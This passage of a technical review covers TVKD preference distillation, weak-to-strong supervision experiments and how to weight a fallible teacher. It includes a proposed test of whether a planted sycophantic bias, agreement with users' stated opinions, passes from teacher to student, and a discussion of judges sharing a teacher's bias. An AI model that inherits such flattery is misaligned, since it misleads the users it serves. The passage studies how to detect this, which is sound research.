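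The preference labels also counteract the teacher's bias, but only if raters care about the trait. If raters are indifferent between a flattering answer and a plain one of the same quality, the log-odds are zero and the target depends only on the teacher's term. If raters already prefer longer answers, a teacher with the same bias adds to the effect.

A small α also limits the shift, as the length example shows, but it shrinks the useful part of the teacher's value by the same factor. If the bias is known and easy to measure, removing it directly would be better. A developer who finds that the value rises by 0.01 per token can subtract 0.01 times the answer's length from each stored value before training. Biases toward a certain tone or flattery are harder to remove because the developer first needs a reliable way to score answers for them.

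### Judges that share the teacher's bias

An inherited bias can also look like an improvement if the judge shares it. Li and colleagues found that leakage through text fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, from 23.6% when they were the same model to 8.9% for models from the same series and 2.8% for different series in the same family. Much of this leakage seems to come from style, since rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut it from 17.5% to 9.0% in one comparison.

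The judges didn't do this by recognizing their own students, since they guessed about as well as chance when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell three students' answers apart 82% of the time, so the answers do carry traces of their teachers.

The reward model in the TVKD experiments appears from its name to be based on Llama 3, so it may be related to the Llama teacher. If it gave higher scores to habits learned from that teacher, the gain over DPO should be larger with the Llama teacher than with the Mistral one. For the Llama-3.2-1B student, the gain was 0.26 with the Llama teacher and 0.25 with the Mistral teacher. This gives no sign of such a bias, although the two DPO baselines differed for unexplained reasons.

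### A planted-bias test

A developer can test whether TVKD passes on a bias by giving the teacher a known one. Agreement with the user's stated opinion suits this test because it occurs in ordinary answers and a judge can recognize it.

1. **Train two teachers.** Start from the same fine-tuned model and train two copies with DPO on the usual pairs, plus 1,000 extra pairs about users' opinions. Label the agreeing answer as preferred for one teacher and the disagreeing answer for the other. As in Kim and Choi's design, comparing the two teachers' students then removes effects that both teachers have in common.
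2. **Check the stored values.** On the pairs that the students will train on, estimate how much d changes when one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, holding length constant. If the teachers write differently but this estimate is the same for both, the soft value probably doesn't contain the planted trait.
3. **Prepare a positive control.** Take one teacher's values and add 1 to the value of every agreeing answer. With α = 0.7 and evenly split labels, this alone should shift a 50% preference to 67%, so it shows whether the rest of the test can detect a bias of known size.
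4. **Train the students.** Use α = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, with five random seeds each. Leave out the 1,000 extra pairs, but make sure that the remaining data includes pairs whose answers differ in agreement. At α = 0.7, also train students on each teacher's offsets after shuffling them randomly across pairs.
5. **Measure the trait on new prompts.** Write 1,000 prompts in which a user states an opinion on a topic absent from the training data. A judge from a different model family than the teacher and student then decides whether each answer agrees, without knowing which student wrote it. People should check a sample of its decisions.

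At α = 0 the teacher has no influence, so the same five students can serve as the baseline for both teachers. The whole test then needs 60 three-hour training runs, including five for the positive control, or about seven and a half days in total. With 1,000 prompts and five seeds, the smallest gap the test could detect between the two teachers' students is roughly 2 percentage points, or somewhat more once variation between training runs is included.

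Some of the prompts should use different wording from the training data, because Razin and colleagues' results suggest that a trait may be tied to particular phrases. Some should also leave out the system prompt used in training, since Nief and colleagues' results suggest that a trait may depend on the context.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap between the two teachers' students grows with α and disappears with shuffled offsets | The bias passes through the teacher's value |
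| The gap is as large with shuffled offsets | The size or spread of the offsets matters, not their connection to particular answers |
| Both teachers' students agree with users more than the baseline, by the same amount | TVKD increases agreement for a reason unrelated to the planted bias |
| Only the positive control changes the students | An offset can pass on the trait, but these teachers' soft values contain too little of it |
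| Even the positive control has no effect | The pairs contain too few examples of the trait, or the labels outweigh the offset |

The analysis should allow for a gap in either direction, since some of Kim and Choi's students moved away from the trait the judge favoured. If there is no gap, the result applies only to this trait, these teachers and these values of α, but it would still give an upper limit on the bias a student inherits under those conditions.

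## Teachers weaker than the student

Kwon and colleagues designed TVKD for a teacher larger than its student, but the loss needs only one number from the teacher for each answer, and a small model can supply that too. Small teachers take little compute to run over large datasets. Researchers also use them as stand-ins for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge.

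### The first weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. They used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and followed three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data.
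2. Have it label the other half, and fine-tune a large model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

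When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task rose, then fell before the end of a single pass over the data as the student began to reproduce the supervisor's errors. Fine-tuning the student beforehand to predict the text of all the answers, preferred or not, recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap.

To reduce this copying of errors, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss. In the formula, CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a label:

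Loss = (1 − w) · CE(student, weak label) + w · CE(student, student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1)

The weight w on the student's own rounded prediction rises from zero to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a 60% chance of being better than answer B, and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. With w = 0.75, the student's target is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0% = 15%, so training pushes its estimate down from 20%, further from the supervisor's. This helps if B is better, but otherwise it reinforces the student's mistake.

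The confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. For reward modelling, the extra fine-tuning on the answers worked best.

### Later results on preference data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on six public preference datasets. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8B Llama model, and a 1.7B Qwen model supervised an 8B Qwen model. With ordinary training on the weak labels, the student beat its supervisor on new pairs from the same dataset in nine of twelve cases. The Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, far more than in the 2023 experiments.

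These percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because the gaps were only about 2 to 5 percentage points. One Qwen student improved on its supervisor by 0.45 points, which counts as recovering 173% of the gap. The confidence term beat ordinary training in only six of the twelve cases, so its success on language tasks doesn't seem to carry over reliably to preferences.

Le and colleagues also tested the students on datasets the students hadn't trained on. They fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on these, compared with 1.0 point on the datasets they had trained on. The weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of the 6.4 points. The rest remained when the strong model learned from human labels, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset. Penalizing changes to the student's internal representations reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points.

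Labels from weak models can also replace human ones in DPO. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained annotator models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels, then used these models to label the remaining pairs. They weighted each pair's DPO loss by 2q − 1, where q is the annotator's probability that its chosen answer is better. A pair with a q of 60% therefore gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a q of 90% gets 0.8.

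The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained student's answers to those of the same student before DPO, averaged over three datasets.

| Student | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

All the results come from single runs, and the students started DPO from different points because each was first fine-tuned on the answers that its own set of labels marked as preferred. A higher percentage could therefore partly reflect a worse starting point. Still, the results suggest that a tiny annotator's labels can be about as useful as human ones, at least on these datasets.

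### Transferring what preference training changed

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the weak model as a reward instead of an annotator. They train a small model with DPO, and its log-ratio becomes the reward for a larger model, whose best policy is then proportional to

π_strong(y|x) · ( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) )^(1/γ)

Here π_strong is the large model before this training, and π_before and π_after are the small model before and after DPO. The loss for an answer of |y| tokens is

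Loss = ( γ log[ π(y|x)/π_strong(y|x) ] − log[ π_after(y|x)/π_before(y|x) ] )² / |y|

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. DPO raises the small model's probability for the better one from 20% to 40%, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. If the large model starts at 50%, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at γ = 1 and 88% at γ = 0.5. The large model ends up with a much higher probability than the small one because it applies the small model's change in odds to its own starting point.

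In the main experiments, Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion parameters taught models with 7 billion. The table compares the results with those of applying DPO directly to the large model.

| Large model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | None | 11.5% | 5.3% | 5.86 |
| | DPO | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.70 |
| | Weak model's log-ratio | 26.8% | 29.0% | 7.00 |
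| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 30.7% | 39.7% | 7.19 |
| | DPO | 32.1% | 39.3% | 7.26 |
| | Weak model's log-ratio | 47.0% | 49.6% | 7.33 |

The small teachers scored only 2.6% and 4.0% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the effect grows in the larger model. A γ below 1 exaggerates the teacher's changes by design, and in a separate dialogue experiment they used γ = 0.1. At that setting, the better answer in the example would get more than 99.9%. A fairer comparison would give DPO an equally weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

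It is harder to explain why a teacher with 500 million parameters, which DPO hadn't improved, still raised the Instruct model's Arena-Hard score to 45.0%. The log-ratio may contain preferences that such a small model can't apply when generating its own answers, or part of the gain may come from a change in style that the judge favors. Training on log-ratios shuffled between answers would help distinguish these explanations.

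Both this method and TVKD turn a preference-trained teacher into a reward, but they differ in most other respects.

| | TVKD | Weak-to-strong preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Large model to small | Small model to large |
| What the teacher provides | Soft value at the end of the answer | Log-ratio for the whole answer |
| Role of preference labels | Train both teacher and student | Train only the teacher |
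| Student's data | Preference pairs | Single answers, even rejected ones |
| Main assumption | The soft value reflects quality | What DPO changed in the small model also suits the large one |

The log-ratio, like ADPA's token-level version, has no arbitrary level, but it is the only reward in the weak-to-strong method, so there are no labels to counteract the teacher's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues didn't test transfer between model families.

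### How much weight a fallible teacher deserves

In TVKD, the teacher's verdict is added to a label, and both can be wrong. Suppose that either answer in a pair is equally likely to be better beforehand. The label picks the better answer with probability p, the teacher does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. If both pick answer A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better) / P(B is better) = p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q)

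Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log( p/(1 − p) ) + log( q/(1 − q) ). TVKD's target margin has the same form, with αd as the second term. For the margin to match the evidence, the offset αd should be log( q/(1 − q) ) when the teacher agrees with the label and −log( q/(1 − q) ) when it disagrees.

| Teacher's accuracy q | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the offset | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

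When each pair has only one label, the offset acts as a weight. If q is 60%, a pair on which the teacher agrees with the label counts 2.25 times as much as one on which it disagrees, and if q is 90%, it counts 81 times as much. Overestimating a teacher's accuracy can therefore effectively remove many pairs from the data.

TVKD's d, the teacher's value for A minus its value for B, also varies in size, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to set α. A developer could instead fit α in the model P(A is better) = σ(αd), using pairs with trusted labels. The fitted α makes the offset equal to the log-odds that the teacher's values support. If α is near zero, the teacher's values add little information about which response is better.

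When the teacher is a small model, its accuracy depends heavily on how the developer obtains its preferences. Afzali and colleagues compared several ways of training their annotators. Preferences inferred from the likelihood of each answer matched the human label about 54% to 55% of the time on average, while a score trained for the purpose matched it 65% of the time. Using these rates as q gives offsets of about 0.2 and 0.6.

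Agreement with the labels understates a teacher's accuracy if the labels contain errors that are independent of the teacher's. If the labels are right 75% of the time, a teacher that agrees with 65% of them is right 80% of the time, and its offset should be 1.39 instead of 0.62. But raters and teacher often share errors. Both may favour a long or confident answer that is wrong, for example, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the teacher is accurate.

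The next table keeps the label's accuracy at 80% and the teacher's at 70%, and changes only how often they are wrong together.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 64% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 14% |
| Only the label right | 24% | 16% |
| Only the teacher right | 14% | 6% |
| Correct offset when they agree | +0.85 | +0.13 |
| Correct offset when they disagree | −0.85 | −0.41 |

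When the teacher and the label share errors, the standard offset of 0.85 is more than six times as large as it should be if they agree, and about twice as large if they disagree. Shared errors are a real risk for TVKD, whose teacher trains on preference labels before scoring the pairs. If it scores the pairs it trained on, it may have memorized some of their wrong labels. A developer can avoid this memorization problem by training one teacher on each half of the data and having each score the other half. That wouldn't remove biases that raters show throughout the dataset.

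In an experiment with simple classifiers, Burns and colleagues found that the student did little better than its supervisor when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. When they replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also studies weak-to-strong gains in terms of complementary knowledge, meaning what one model knows and the other doesn't.

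TVKD fixes its offset before training, so when the label and the teacher are both wrong about a pair, the offset strengthens the wrong update regardless of what the student has already learned. The confidence term uses the student's own prediction, which can outweigh a wrong label. This makes more sense when the student is stronger than the teacher. A 1-billion-parameter student learning from an 8-billion-parameter teacher is less able to correct wrong labels this way.

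### The teachers tested with TVKD

Kwon and colleagues tried three kinds of teacher for their Llama-3.2-1B student on HelpSteer2: the usual DPO-trained one, one fine-tuned only on good answers, and the publicly released Instruct version. The table also includes their plain DPO scores from the main experiment.

| Student's training | MT-Bench | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| TVKD, DPO-trained teacher | 3.98 | −1.21 |
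| TVKD, fine-tuned teacher | 3.73 | −1.46 |
| TVKD, Instruct teacher | 3.96 | −1.56 |
| Plain DPO, no teacher | 3.77 | −1.22 |

They conclude that the method is relatively robust to the teacher's quality, because it beat DCKD with every teacher. Plain DPO is a stronger baseline. The student of the fine-tuned teacher scored below DPO on both measures, and the student of the Instruct teacher scored above DPO on one and well below it on the other. The MT-Bench differences are all small enough to be noise.

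The fine-tuned and DPO-trained teachers themselves scored almost the same on MT-Bench, 5.58 and 5.63. If the difference between their students is real, preference training made the teacher's value estimates more useful without making its answers much better. All three teachers were larger than the student, and Kwon and colleagues say they didn't test weak or mismatched teachers. No published result shows whether TVKD works with a teacher smaller than its student.

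### Aligning before distilling

Developers who want a small model often distil a large one first and then train the small model on preferences, because preference training takes less compute on a smaller model. Cha and Cho (2025) argue for the opposite order in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviours and drop rare ones. If a desirable behaviour is lost, the small model rarely produces it, and preference training penalizes moving away from a reference model that lacks it.

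For DPO, their argument concerns how the reference model ranks the two answers. If it makes the preferred answer a thousand times less likely than the rejected one, the pair still starts with the usual weight of one half, but the margin has reached 6.9β by the time the student gives the two answers equal probability. At β = 1 the weight has then fallen to 0.001, and the student gets almost no further push towards the preferred answer. At β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.33, so the problem depends heavily on β.

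Cha and Cho first tested the idea on mixtures of Gaussian distributions, where they could remove behaviours one by one. They then used SmolLM2 models to compare two approaches, either aligning a 360-million-parameter model and then distilling it into a 135-million-parameter model, or distilling first and then aligning the smaller model. Aligning first gave higher rewards and more stable results with both PPO and DPO. With DPO, the model distilled first covered slightly more of the original range of text.

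The language-model test is narrow. Every text began with the word "The", the reward was the likelihood under another small model, and each result is an average of three runs. The larger model also had more capacity to learn the reward, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference.

TVKD only partly follows their advice. It trains the teacher on preferences first, but the student then trains on preferences from its own, narrower starting point. A positive offset can only partly compensate for a poor reference model. At α = 0.7 and β = 2, cancelling the thousandfold gap in the example would take a value difference d of about 20. Weak-to-strong preference optimization keeps the large model as the reference, so the student can retain behaviours that the small teacher has lost. But the teacher's log-ratio may be a poor guide to answers that the teacher would almost never write.
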